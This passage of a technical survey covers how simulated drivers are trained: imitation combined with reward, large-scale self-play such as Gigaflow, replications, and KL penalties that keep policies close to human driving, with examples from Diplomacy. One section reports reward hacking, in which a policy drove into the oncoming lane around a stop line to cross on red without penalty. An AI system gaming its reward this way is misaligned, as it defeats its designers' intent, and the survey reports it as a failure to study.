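The reward $R$ concerns only safety. It is zero in normal driving and negative when the car is within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. Where recordings are plentiful, the second term teaches the car how people drive. In rare situations, which have few recordings, the car learns mainly from the reward.

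The training data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The researchers ranked ten-second segments by how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in them, and trained on the hardest 10%. All other road users replayed their recorded movements. In the table, a failure means colliding or leaving the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

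| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combination cut failures by 38% on the hardest scenes compared with adversarial imitation. It had no advantage over all scenes, and its cars covered about a tenth less distance. Such caution is also unlike human driving. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety.

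Lu and colleagues also examined 40 failures from each of the two best methods. Adversarial imitation mostly clipped objects or left the road, both of which the reward penalises directly. The combined policy more often ended up in the wrong lane (7 cases against none), which the reward did not cover, or in the path of a replayed car (15 against 6). Replayed cars cannot react, so it is hard to tell how many of those 15 were real mistakes.

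Later work applies the same idea to the traffic around the automated car. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, fine-tuned a pretrained behaviour model with closed-loop reinforcement learning, which improved its overall score and collision rate in the Waymo challenge. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* trains a small SMART model further with reinforcement learning after cloning and closed-loop supervised training.

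*RLFTSim* uses the realism score itself as the reward, together with a KL penalty that holds the model near its pretrained version. The score rates a whole set of 32 simulated futures at once, so it doesn't show which of them were good. RLFTSim therefore computes the score again with each future left out in turn:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{score}_{-j} - \mathrm{score}_{-i}.$$

Suppose there are four futures, and leaving out each one in turn gives scores of 0.74, 0.76, 0.75 and 0.75. The mean is 0.75, so the first future gets a reward of 0.01 because the score without it is 0.01 below the mean. The second gets −0.01, and the other two get 0. RLFTSim rejects distance from the recorded path as a reward because a car that has taken a different course shouldn't jerk back to the old one.

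Adding a reward can therefore raise or lower realism, depending on what the reward measures. Lu and colleagues' safety reward reduced crashes but made driving slower. A realism reward raises the score it is based on, but it also reinforces any flaws in that score. High realism does not require reinforcement learning, since AutoWorld, trained by imitation alone, scores about as high as RLFTSim.

### The case for imitation and its limits

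The leading models on the realism score all learned from recordings first. Imitation teaches them varied behavior that a designer would struggle to specify, such as how often parked cars leave or how people negotiate who goes first. Zhang and colleagues show a parking lot in which the same model is started several times from the same moment. A parked car pulls out in one run and stays put in two others, while a pedestrian and two vehicles settle who goes first in different ways. That variety is often the aim when a model supplies the traffic for someone else's test.

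Learning this way takes a lot of recorded driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues tested cloned policies in log replay, where the policies drove only the recording car. The policies arrived without colliding or leaving the road in 24% of cases after training on 10 minutes of data, and in 67% after training on 30 hours. Lu and colleagues' cloned policy failed in 7.66% of the hardest scenes after training on 40,000 difficult segments, about 110 hours, and in 5.79% after training on ten times as many segments.

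Imitators also do worse when they control every road user. In that setting, SMART collides far more often than self-play agents. In the bound above, a scene with $N$ road users has up to $N$ times the chance of a first mistake at each step, and one road user's mistake changes what its neighbours see. With ten road users, the worst-case extra cost per road user is therefore ten times as high. CAT-K reduces this problem only partly, because it keeps every road user close to the recording, so the model gets little practice beside a neighbour that has made a serious mistake. SMART also samples each road user's next half-second of motion independently, so two cars can both enter the same gap.

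## Shaping behaviour by reward and randomisation, without human data

A designer who has no recordings of human driving, or does not want to depend on them, can try to write human habits into the reward. The designer can also vary the simulated drivers so much during training that a convention that works only among copies of the same policy is no longer useful. Gigaflow, a simulator and training system from Apple, combines both methods. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes a policy that drove 1.6 billion kilometres in Gigaflow without any human driving data.

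### Gigaflow's roads and drivers

Training used eight synthetic maps from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 136 kilometres of lanes. The program stretched, sheared and mirrored them to make 128 variants. Mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the policy must learn to follow the direction of its lane, because one that always kept right would fail on some maps. The left/right game therefore never arises, since the lane directions determine which side to use.

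Each scene has 1 to 150 agents. Each agent starts at a random place and has a random destination, with up to three waypoints in between. A drive can last six minutes, compared with nine seconds in a WOMD scene. Every 0.3 seconds, each agent chooses one of 12 combinations of forward and sideways jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

An agent observes the lanes up to 200 metres away, the nearby road edges, traffic lights and the 20 nearest road users. It also observes how far each piece of lane is from the agent's next waypoint, much as a navigation system shows. It does not observe other agents' destinations, accelerations or driving styles.

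### The reward, term by term

The reward is the sum of nine terms, and the lane-keeping term has two parts. The program draws many of the weights at random for each agent at the start of an episode. In the table, $w$ is the weight for that row.

| Term | Reward or cost | Range drawn for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 at each waypoint, and at the destination if slower than 3 m/s | Arrival distance 2–12 m |
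| Collision | −($w$ + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | $w$ from 0 to 3 |
| Off-road | −$w$ | $w$ from 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | −$w$ per step for each limit exceeded (3 m/s² forward or braking, 3 m/s² sideways, 5 m/s³ jerk) | $w$ from 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | Cost for facing against the lane, larger at speed | Weight 0.00025–0.025, speed factor 0–1 |
| Lane centre | Cost that grows with distance from a preferred line | Weight 0.00025–0.0075, line up to 0.5 m off centre |
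| Forward speed | +0.0025 per second when moving along the lane above 2.5 m/s | Fixed |
| Reversing | −$w$ per second | $w$ from 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Red light | −$w$ for crossing the stop line | $w$ from 0 to 1 |
| Time | −0.000025 per second, except when standing still | Fixed |

These ranges produce very different drivers. An agent with the strictest lane-direction settings loses about 0.28 of reward per second when it drives against the traffic at 10 m/s, so in four seconds it loses more than it gains by reaching a waypoint. An agent with the laxest settings loses 0.00025 per second and may well take a short cut against the traffic.

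Gigaflow uses a discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so a ten-second delay reduces the value of later rewards by about 3%. With the discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1 seconds used in the earlier calculations, the same delay would reduce it by 63%. Gigaflow's agents therefore have much less reason to hurry.

Some impatience remains, and it can give agents a reason to run red lights. Suppose an agent at a red light still has rewards worth 2 ahead of it. Waiting ten seconds reduces their value by about 0.07, so only agents with a red-light weight below 0.07, about 7% of them, would gain by driving through. Waiting a minute would reduce it by 0.36, and about 36% of agents would gain by driving through. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights in training to ten seconds, and found that the agents still waited at the much longer red lights in the tests.

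Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this a "minimalistic reward function". Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues object in their 2026 study that it took nine tuned terms plus randomisation, whereas their own reward has only a goal term and a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. Each term in Gigaflow is simple, and drawing the weights from wide ranges spares the designer from finding exact values. However, although Gigaflow uses no human data, its designers supplied a good deal of human knowledge. Several terms address problems that arose without them or might have arisen. The forward-speed term helps agents avoid gridlock, and the time penalty stops when an agent stands still so that it will wait at a junction. The lane terms directly encode that a car should face along its lane and stay near the middle.

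### One network, many drivers

Each agent's reward weights are also inputs to the policy. This reward conditioning lets a single network learn a different way of driving for each set of weights. A developer can then make the policy more cautious or more aggressive by changing these inputs, without retraining, and use it as test traffic in several styles.

To find out which weights matter, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random sets, ran them all in the same nuPlan scenes and grouped the resulting paths. The preferred position within the lane explained the most variation, followed by the arrival distance. An agent with a low lane-direction weight would make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it, and one with a low comfort weight took sharper turns.

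Because an agent cannot observe its neighbours' reward weights, it cannot rely on them to make room. If cutting into a small gap saves five seconds and rewards worth 2 are still ahead, the time saved is worth about 0.03. A cautious agent's penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 4, so cutting in is worthwhile only if the driver behind fails to brake less than about once in 120 times. Copies that all avoid crashes would easily brake that reliably. A population that includes reckless drivers may not, so the agent learns to leave more room, which a slow-reacting person behind it would also need.

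Gigaflow also includes other kinds of unreliable driver. Up to 5% of agents are occasionally unable to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The policy controls these agents the rest of the time, but Gigaflow leaves their experience out of training.

Domain randomisation is the wider practice of varying the simulator so that a policy does not depend on its details. Gigaflow varies the agents' top speed, their response to the throttle and steering, and their size, which ranges from roughly that of a pedestrian to that of a seven-metre vehicle. It adds noise to their movements and hides a random part of the map from them. It also switches off all the traffic lights in a fifth of the episodes.

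### A trillion steps

Most driving is uneventful and teaches the policy little once it can keep to a lane. Gigaflow therefore discards most of its data before each PPO update. It drops every decision whose advantage satisfies

$$|\hat A_t| < 0.01\,\bar A_{\max},$$

where $\bar A_{\max}$ is a running average of the largest advantage in each batch. If that average is 2, any decision that turned out within 0.02 of what the network expected goes. A car alone on a straight road rarely passes the test, while one that has just misjudged a merge does.

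The filter removed about 80% of the data and raised training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. In a smaller comparison run, a policy trained without the filter scored much lower on one set of CARLA routes and failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

The full run covered over a trillion steps, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. It cost less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 in total. Agents learned some skills very late. In a test where several motorway lanes narrowed to one, agents from the leftmost lane usually failed to merge after five billion steps of training, and all agents merged reliably only after 100 billion, or about 950 years of driving. Agents needed the full trillion steps to handle a junction where road closures forced three streams of traffic into one. The 2026 runs by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues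 covered 63 years of driving, so much more practice might have removed some of the faults in their plain self-play policy.

### Results in rule-driven traffic

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy, without further training, on CARLA routes, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator that runs WOMD scenes. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Gigaflow | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 93 | 90 |
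| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, val14 scenes | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

Most competitors were built for one benchmark, so a single policy that leads on all three is a strong result. CARLA is the least independent test, because the training maps were variants of CARLA's own. The researchers devised the Waymax score, which combines distance covered with collision and off-road rates.

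The abstract misleadingly describes the policy as driving "amidst human drivers". The scenes came from recordings, but versions of IDM controlled the other vehicles in both nuPlan and Waymax. *nuPlan-R* showed that rankings in IDM traffic can reverse when the other cars behave more like people.

The researchers also watched recordings of the policy's collisions to judge what caused them. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Nine were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four involved pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two involved another vehicle running a red light. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers attributed 55.6% of these to IDM cars and 41.7% to starting positions in which the car was already in contact with something. They judged only the remaining five to be avoidable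 and the policy's fault.

The researchers were judging their own policy, but they published the videos, and the explanations are plausible given how simple these test drivers are. The audit does not address whether a person would have been where the policy's car was. This matters because an IDM car in Waymax follows its recorded path and cannot steer around a car that has stopped somewhere unexpected, and the policy was on average 5.9 metres from where the recorded driver had been.

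On the 2023 version of Waymo's realism score, Gigaflow reached 0.62. A policy that never moves scored 0.50 and recorded driving scored 0.72, so Gigaflow closed a little over half the gap between them. It beat several of the imitation models from that year's challenge, but the best of those scored 0.66. Pedestrians in this test followed a simple script instead of the learned policy. The researchers added random jitter of about a centimetre to all positions, which raised the score by 0.02, presumably because the recordings contain sensor noise. Gigaflow's speeds were clearly less realistic than those in recorded driving, with a likelihood of 0.26 against 0.56.

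The policy reportedly drove for 17.5 years, or more than three million kilometres, between incidents in a test where 50 copies of it shared the road with no other road users. The researchers set every copy to the highest collision and off-road penalties, removed the noise from their movements and let them decide 15 times a second. They also made each vehicle appear 10 centimetres larger on each side to add clearance.

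For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States. This is weak evidence of how safe the agents would be among people, because the test used only cautious copies of one network, and not all human drivers are cautious. The test does show that self-play can produce traffic that runs for a very long time without breaking down, which is useful in a simulator. Plain self-play agents in the 2025 study by Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, also driving among copies of themselves, crashed about once every 20 kilometres, though on different roads and from more difficult starting positions.

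### An attempt to repeat it in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu. They trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes, using a reward modelled on Gigaflow's. Each scene covered a 200-metre square with 32 agents, parked cars and pedestrians on fixed paths. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the better one, a Transformer, was trained on only 57 years of simulated driving.

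They also varied each car's tyre grip and its response to the controls, and hid these values from the policy. Policies trained without varied responses to the controls made no useful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little.

The Transformer scored 29, 17 and 23 on the three sets of CARLA routes, while Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92. On Waymax, the Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. It is impossible to say how much of the gap is due to the smaller network, the shorter training or the unfamiliar maps. The researchers examined the failures closely and found that many had little to do with general driving skill. The Transformer was involved in only 15 collisions with other vehicles across all the CARLA routes, roughly as many as Gigaflow.

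Traffic lights accounted for many of the lost points. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations, and about 84% occurred because CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, while the training reward did not. In the rest, the policy exploited the simulator's stop lines, which cross only the incoming lane. The car moved into the oncoming lane, passed the end of the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward in a way the designer did not intend. Gigaflow committed very few red-light violations with what seems to be a similar rule, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

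The researchers deliberately gave no penalty for driving past stop signs. The Tartu map does not distinguish them from yield signs, which are far more common there, so the researchers treated them all as yield signs. In 62% of its 117 stop-sign violations, the policy had no need to give way. In 24% it stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and caused a dangerous situation. The main text of the Gigaflow paper mentions a penalty for stop signs, but the appendix defines one only for red lights, so it is unclear whether Gigaflow had a stop-sign penalty.

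### Which traffic rules emerged

Sisask and colleagues then built scenes on the Tartu map to test individual rules. In 128 scenes, the car had to turn but started in the wrong lane. It moved to the correct lane before turning in all but one. For right turns, it usually changed lanes almost at once, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn. A driver behind would probably find the late change abrupt, even though it breaks no rule.

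The policy was much less human-like when giving way. In 63 scenes, a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line were on course to collide. Copies of the policy drove both cars and never crashed. But in 59% of the scenes, the main-road car gave way to the side-road car, the reverse of what the yield line requires. Hiding the yield lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene.

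This is the clearest example so far of a convention that works in self-play but that people do not share. The two copies agree on who goes first, perhaps from their positions and speeds, without needing the sign. A person driving on the main road would expect to keep going. If the side-road car pulled out expecting that driver to slow down, the driver would have to brake without warning.

Pedestrians fared somewhat better. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in 39% of scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, the policy stopped in 14%, drove behind them in 71% and cut across in front in 15%. Driving behind a moving pedestrian is often sensible, but one would also expect it from a policy trained with pedestrians on fixed paths, who never hesitate or turn back.

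Sisask and colleagues also found that the random weights produced different drivers, but mostly at the extremes. Agents with an off-road weight below 0.25 left the road more often, while above that the weight made no visible difference. In 49% of collisions, at least one driver had a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs include such a driver. These agents may be too reckless to resemble any real driver. In the Tartu reward, a driver with a collision weight of zero loses nothing by crashing, whereas in Gigaflow even the most reckless driver loses 0.1 for each metre per second of speed.

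### Pedestrians, cyclists and unusual scenes

In Gigaflow, a pedestrian is a very small vehicle that steers like a bicycle and follows the same rewards as a car. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each type of road user its own way of moving and its own reward. Pedestrians can turn on the spot and have a separate action for standing still. They lose reward for walking in the road away from a crossing, and their reward has no lane terms. Cyclists receive a small bonus for riding near the edge of the road. A car that hits a pedestrian receives twice the usual collision penalty. The three types share the part of the network that processes the scene but have separate memories and outputs.

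SHRED reached a 2023 realism score of 0.631, slightly above Gigaflow's 0.619, while also controlling the pedestrians. A version of SHRED that gave all road users the same dynamics and rewards scored 0.604, below Gigaflow, so using separate dynamics and rewards for different road users appears to matter more than the rest of the design.

Chang and colleagues used the 2024 version of the score to test giving all road users the same dynamics, the same rewards, or both. Sharing dynamics lowered the score from 0.721 to 0.718, sharing rewards lowered it to 0.714, and sharing both lowered it to 0.686. Cars had the largest drop, from 0.742 to 0.699, although the shared rewards were designed for cars. The shared dynamics were those of a pedestrian, so some of the drop reflects cars moving like people on foot.

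The test of the policy as a driver is easier to interpret. It used InterPlan, a set of nuPlan scenes altered to include roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and other rare events. On the standard 80 scenes, SHRED scored 67.5 and a version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the scores were closer, at 70.1 and 66.7. This suggests that training among realistic pedestrians and cyclists helps most in scenes where they cause the difficulty.

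*TerraZero* instead scripts rare events. It uses only the maps from Waymo's and nuPlan's recordings and fills them with a random mixture of learned agents and rule-driven road users. The rule-driven ones include IDM cars with cautious or assertive settings, parked lorries, crashed cars, construction workers and pedestrians who cross in the middle of a block. They also break the symmetry of self-play, because the policy can't coordinate with a driver that isn't a copy of it. The simulator penalises running stop signs and red lights, and a car must stay below a set speed for a short time before the stop line counts as cleared.

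One *TerraZero* policy scored 94.2 on nuPlan's val14 scenes, slightly ahead of Gigaflow, and 70.9 on InterPlan's 80 scenes, ahead of SHRED and of the best earlier planner, a rule-based one that scored 63.7. The InterPlan result is probably more informative. The rule-based planner reached that score only with a setting that lowered its val14 score, while TerraZero did well on both without changing the network. TerraZero was helped by training that included roadworks and jaywalkers much like those in the test.

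TerraZero also tested whether self-play policies learn which side of the road to use. A policy trained only on American maps scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The policy took the convention from the maps, which specify the direction of each lane. This helps when a developer moves to a new country, but the policy would have no convention to follow on an unmarked road.

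### From map data to camera images

All these policies receive exact lists of positions and speeds, while a real car has to work from cameras or other sensors. Self-play entirely on images would be very slow, because image networks take a lot of computation to train and reinforcement learning needs billions of steps. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small Gigaflow-style policy on positions and used it as a teacher. A larger student network then drove every car in a simulator that renders simple coloured boxes, and learned from what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reached. Finally, they retrained only the part of the student that processes images, using pairs of real photographs and rendered versions of the same scenes. On HUGSIM, a test with realistic images, the student scored 38.5, against 35.7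 for the same network trained on human driving. Its average speed in collisions was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the human-trained network. It did worse in the most hostile scenes, where it often gave way and got stuck. Training on boxes also cannot prepare a policy for debris or bad weather, and the study did not test this policy in a real car.

### What a reward can bring out and what it must spell out

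Agents rewarded for arriving safely learn habits that benefit themselves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues saw agents take turns at merges, clear gridlock and reroute around accidents, though none of these behaviours had its own reward term. The agents also adapted to others, overtaking a car that stopped unexpectedly ahead and using the gap left by a stopped oncoming car to make a three-point turn. Randomised partners strengthen such habits by making it risky to rely on others to behave well. A designer can probably leave these habits to self-play, given enough training.

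The training reward gives agents little reason to learn habits that benefit someone else or merely settle who goes first. At the Tartu junctions, both cars reach their destinations whichever goes first, so the reward gives them almost no reason to prefer the order the sign gives. A tiny incentive should change this. Going first might save three seconds, which adds about 0.02 to the return with Gigaflow's discount and future rewards totalling 2, so any reliable penalty larger than that should make the side-road car wait.

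Failing to give way is hard to detect. Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a line. A designer could penalise a side-road car whenever it makes a main-road car brake, but would then need a threshold for how much braking is too much. If the main-road car runs the same policy and slows early and gently, the violation may go undetected. Chang and colleagues also warn that right-of-way conventions may not emerge unless the reward or the dynamics capture them. Running a red light is easier to define than failing to give way, but the policy still learned to drive around the end of the line.

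A designer can easily write a reward term for speed, following distance or the size of an acceptable gap, but the normal values depend on how people drive. SHRED trains without demonstrations, yet Chang and colleagues took its vehicle sizes from WOMD and set its comfort limits for cars from the top few per cent of accelerations and jerks in the same data. Even so, SHRED's speed likelihood on the 2023 realism score was 0.35, compared with 0.26 for Gigaflow and 0.56 for recorded driving. Recordings contain much more information about how fast people drive than a few limits can convey.

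A designer could keep adding reward terms, but each would need a definition that the policy cannot exploit and a value that matches what people do. Sisask and colleagues suggest learning from human data where the right reward is hard to specify, and Rowe and colleagues expect the most capable real-world policies to combine human data with self-play.

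## Penalising departures from a model of human drivers

A designer can keep the simple reward for arriving safely and add a penalty for acting unlike people. The penalty requires a model of how people act, which can be a policy cloned from recorded driving. This policy can work even if it crashes too often to drive by itself, because it is used only to identify which actions are normal. The reward still teaches the agent to arrive safely.

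### Two directions of the divergence

Let $\tau(a\mid o)$ be the probability that the anchor, which stays fixed during training, gives to action $a$ after observation $o$. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from the anchor. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

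$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the anchor is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, but its size depends on which distribution comes first. KL(policy‖anchor) averages over the actions the policy takes, so it is large when the policy does things people rarely do. KL(anchor‖policy) averages over the actions people take, so it is large when the policy has stopped doing things people do.

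Suppose the anchor always waits at a parked van and the policy waits only half the time. KL(anchor‖policy) is then $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while KL(policy‖anchor) is infinite, because the policy sometimes doesn't wait and the anchor always does. If the anchor waits half the time and the policy always waits, the two values swap.

### What the best policy looks like

For a single decision, the best policy has an exact formula. Let $Q(a)$ be the value of action $a$, meaning the reward the agent can expect if it takes that action, and use KL(policy‖anchor). The agent maximises

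$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

Define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(a) = \lambda\,[\log\pi^*(a) - \log\tau(a) + \log Z]$. Putting this into the objective cancels the anchor and leaves

$$\lambda\log Z - \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

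The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each of the anchor's probabilities by $e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A large $\lambda$ keeps the policy near the anchor, while a small $\lambda$ makes it nearly always take the action with the highest $Q(a)$.

The driving studies use KL(anchor‖policy), which gives a different formula. Adding a little probability to action $a$ now improves the objective at the rate $Q(a)+\lambda\,\tau(a)/\pi(a)$. At the best policy this rate is the same for every action, since otherwise moving probability from one action to another would help. Calling the common rate $\alpha$ gives

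$$\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)},$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, set the two formulas side by side.

The earlier example of the parked van shows how they differ. Going first was worth 0.67 and waiting 0.55, a difference of 0.12. Suppose people wait 95% of the time. The table shows how often the best policy waits.

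| $\lambda$ | KL(policy‖anchor) | KL(anchor‖policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.06 | 72% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 8% |

If the penalty is KL(policy‖anchor), a human habit that lowers reward fades exponentially as the penalty weight $\lambda$ shrinks. If it is KL(anchor‖policy), the habit fades only in proportion to $\lambda$, so some of it remains even when the penalty is weak.

KL(anchor‖policy) protects less than KL(policy‖anchor) against manoeuvres that no person would attempt. Suppose the anchor gives such a manoeuvre zero probability, and it is worth $\Delta$ more than every other action. KL(policy‖anchor) rules it out completely. Under KL(anchor‖policy), the best policy performs it with probability $1-\lambda/\Delta$ whenever $\Delta$ exceeds $\lambda$, which is half the time for $\Delta=0.12$ and $\lambda=0.06$. In practice, an anchor that is a neural network gives every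 action nonzero probability, so even KL(policy‖anchor) only discourages the manoeuvre.

The only part of KL(anchor‖policy) that depends on the policy is $-\sum_a\tau(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is the behavioural cloning loss with the anchor's action probabilities as targets. Ordinary cloning has targets only for situations in the recordings, whereas the anchor provides them wherever the policy drives, although far from the recordings they are guesses.

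### The left/right game with an anchor

In the left/right game a copy drives the other car, so a policy that keeps right with probability $p$ faces values of $2p-1$ for keeping right and $1-2p$ for keeping left. Give it an anchor that keeps right 95% of the time and use KL(policy‖anchor). The formula for the best policy then requires

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,e^{(4p-2)/\lambda},$$

or, writing $\operatorname{logit} p$ for $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$,

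$$\operatorname{logit} p = \operatorname{logit} 0.95 + \frac{4p-2}{\lambda}.$$

Self-play can settle only at a value of $p$ that satisfies this equation. At $\lambda=0.5$ the only such value is $p\approx0.999$, and the policy ends up keeping right whatever value of $p$ it started from.

At $\lambda=0.2$ there are three equilibrium probabilities of keeping right. One is almost exactly 1, and another is about 0.001, where the policy nearly always keeps left. The third, about 0.31, is a tipping point. Policies that start above it drift towards keeping right, and those that start below it drift towards keeping left. When everyone else keeps left, a car that moves to the right gets −1 instead of +1. At $\lambda=0.2$ that loss divides the odds of keeping right by about 22,000, far more than the anchor's 19-to-1 preference for the right can offset.

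The left-hand convention disappears only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.31. This threshold is higher when the anchor is less certain, at about 0.54 if the anchor keeps right 70% of the time. So penalising departures from human driving does not guarantee the human convention, and a weak penalty may make the policy follow the wrong convention only slightly less often.

An untrained policy starts near $p=0.5$, above the tipping point, so in this game even the weak penalty works if it applies from the beginning. It is more likely to fail if plain self-play has fixed a habit before the penalty is added. It is also more likely to fail if one network drives in many situations, since a habit from one can carry over and put the policy on the wrong side of the tipping point in another.

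With KL(anchor‖policy), the left-hand convention persists when $\lambda$ is below about 0.27. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the policy keeps right 13% of the time, so two copies collide in 22% of meetings, and testing the policy against copies of itself would reveal the problem. The left-hand policy under KL(policy‖anchor) would pass that test because it collides with its copies only about once in 600 meetings.

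Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, measured how well an anchor selects an equilibrium in six small two-player zero-sum games, including Kuhn poker, a three-card game. When the anchor was itself an equilibrium, training ended close to it, with an average error of 0.002 in the probability that distinguishes one equilibrium from another. The equilibrium reached depended on the anchor, not on the policy that training started from.

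That is more encouraging than the left/right game, but the equilibria of a zero-sum game form a connected set, so training can move gradually from one to another, whereas any mixture of keeping left and keeping right leads to collisions. Leal also found that a fixed anchor that was not an equilibrium left the players exploitable. A cloned driver is that kind of anchor, since it makes mistakes that nobody would want to keep.

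### Board games: from search to training

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied the penalty while a program was choosing its move, without changing the trained networks. For chess and Go, it used a result by Grill and colleagues that the standard search method, Monte Carlo tree search, already approximately solves the KL(anchor‖policy) problem, with a weight that shrinks as the search goes on. Jacob and colleagues used a network trained on human games as the anchor and adjusted the weight.

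A chess network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding the search raised this to 54.3%, but with the weakest penalty it fell to 52.4%. In Go, the search raised accuracy on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%. At some settings, the search predicted human moves better than the network alone and beat it in more than 90% of games. Good players also consider the consequences of their moves, so a moderate amount of search makes a program's moves more like theirs.

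In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues penalised KL(policy‖anchor) for every player in the search. At $\lambda=0.1$ the program predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that network. At $\lambda=0.001$ it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and about 6% in accuracy.

They also proved that, in the long run, the program's average policy satisfies

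$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)\le \frac{D}{\lambda},$$

where $D$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. The idea is that copying the anchor is always an option and costs no penalty, so the program accepts a penalty only if it gains at least as much in reward, and it can never gain more than $D$. The bound holds for games with many players and mixed motives, but it is loose. In the left/right game $D$ is 2, and a policy that always keeps left has a divergence of 3.0 from the 95% anchor. The bound excludes that policy only when $\lambda$ is above 0.67, about twice the value actually needed.

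Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, moved the penalty into self-play training. Their agent, Diplodocus, keeps the same human anchor throughout. When it searches for a move, it draws a random $\lambda$ for each player, to allow for some who stick closely to human habits and others who calculate more.

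Diplodocus then chooses its own orders with a very small $\lambda$, 0.0001 on every turn but the first. At that weight, if one order is worth 0.1 percentage points more of the final score than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 22,000, so the penalty hardly restrains the agent. It plays well with people mainly because it expects the other players to behave like people.

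This agent was used in the tournament with 62 human participants mentioned earlier. Four bots each played 50 of the 200 games, always with six anonymous people. Seven equal players would each average 14.3%. The ranks are among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Bot | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the penalty, $\lambda$ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
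| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with the penalty, $\lambda$ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to a clone of human players | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Plain self-play | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people, or even that it beats BRBot. Its advantage over plain self-play is much clearer. Three expert players who judged the bots' games without knowing which bot was which all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

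The study also tested whether starting from human play is enough. One agent, DNVI, began with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play without a penalty, and its play drifted away from that of humans. In games with players drawn at random from a pool of bots, its average score was 15%, against 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Starting near the human convention may be enough in a game with a few clear-cut equilibria, but here the policy needed the penalty throughout training.

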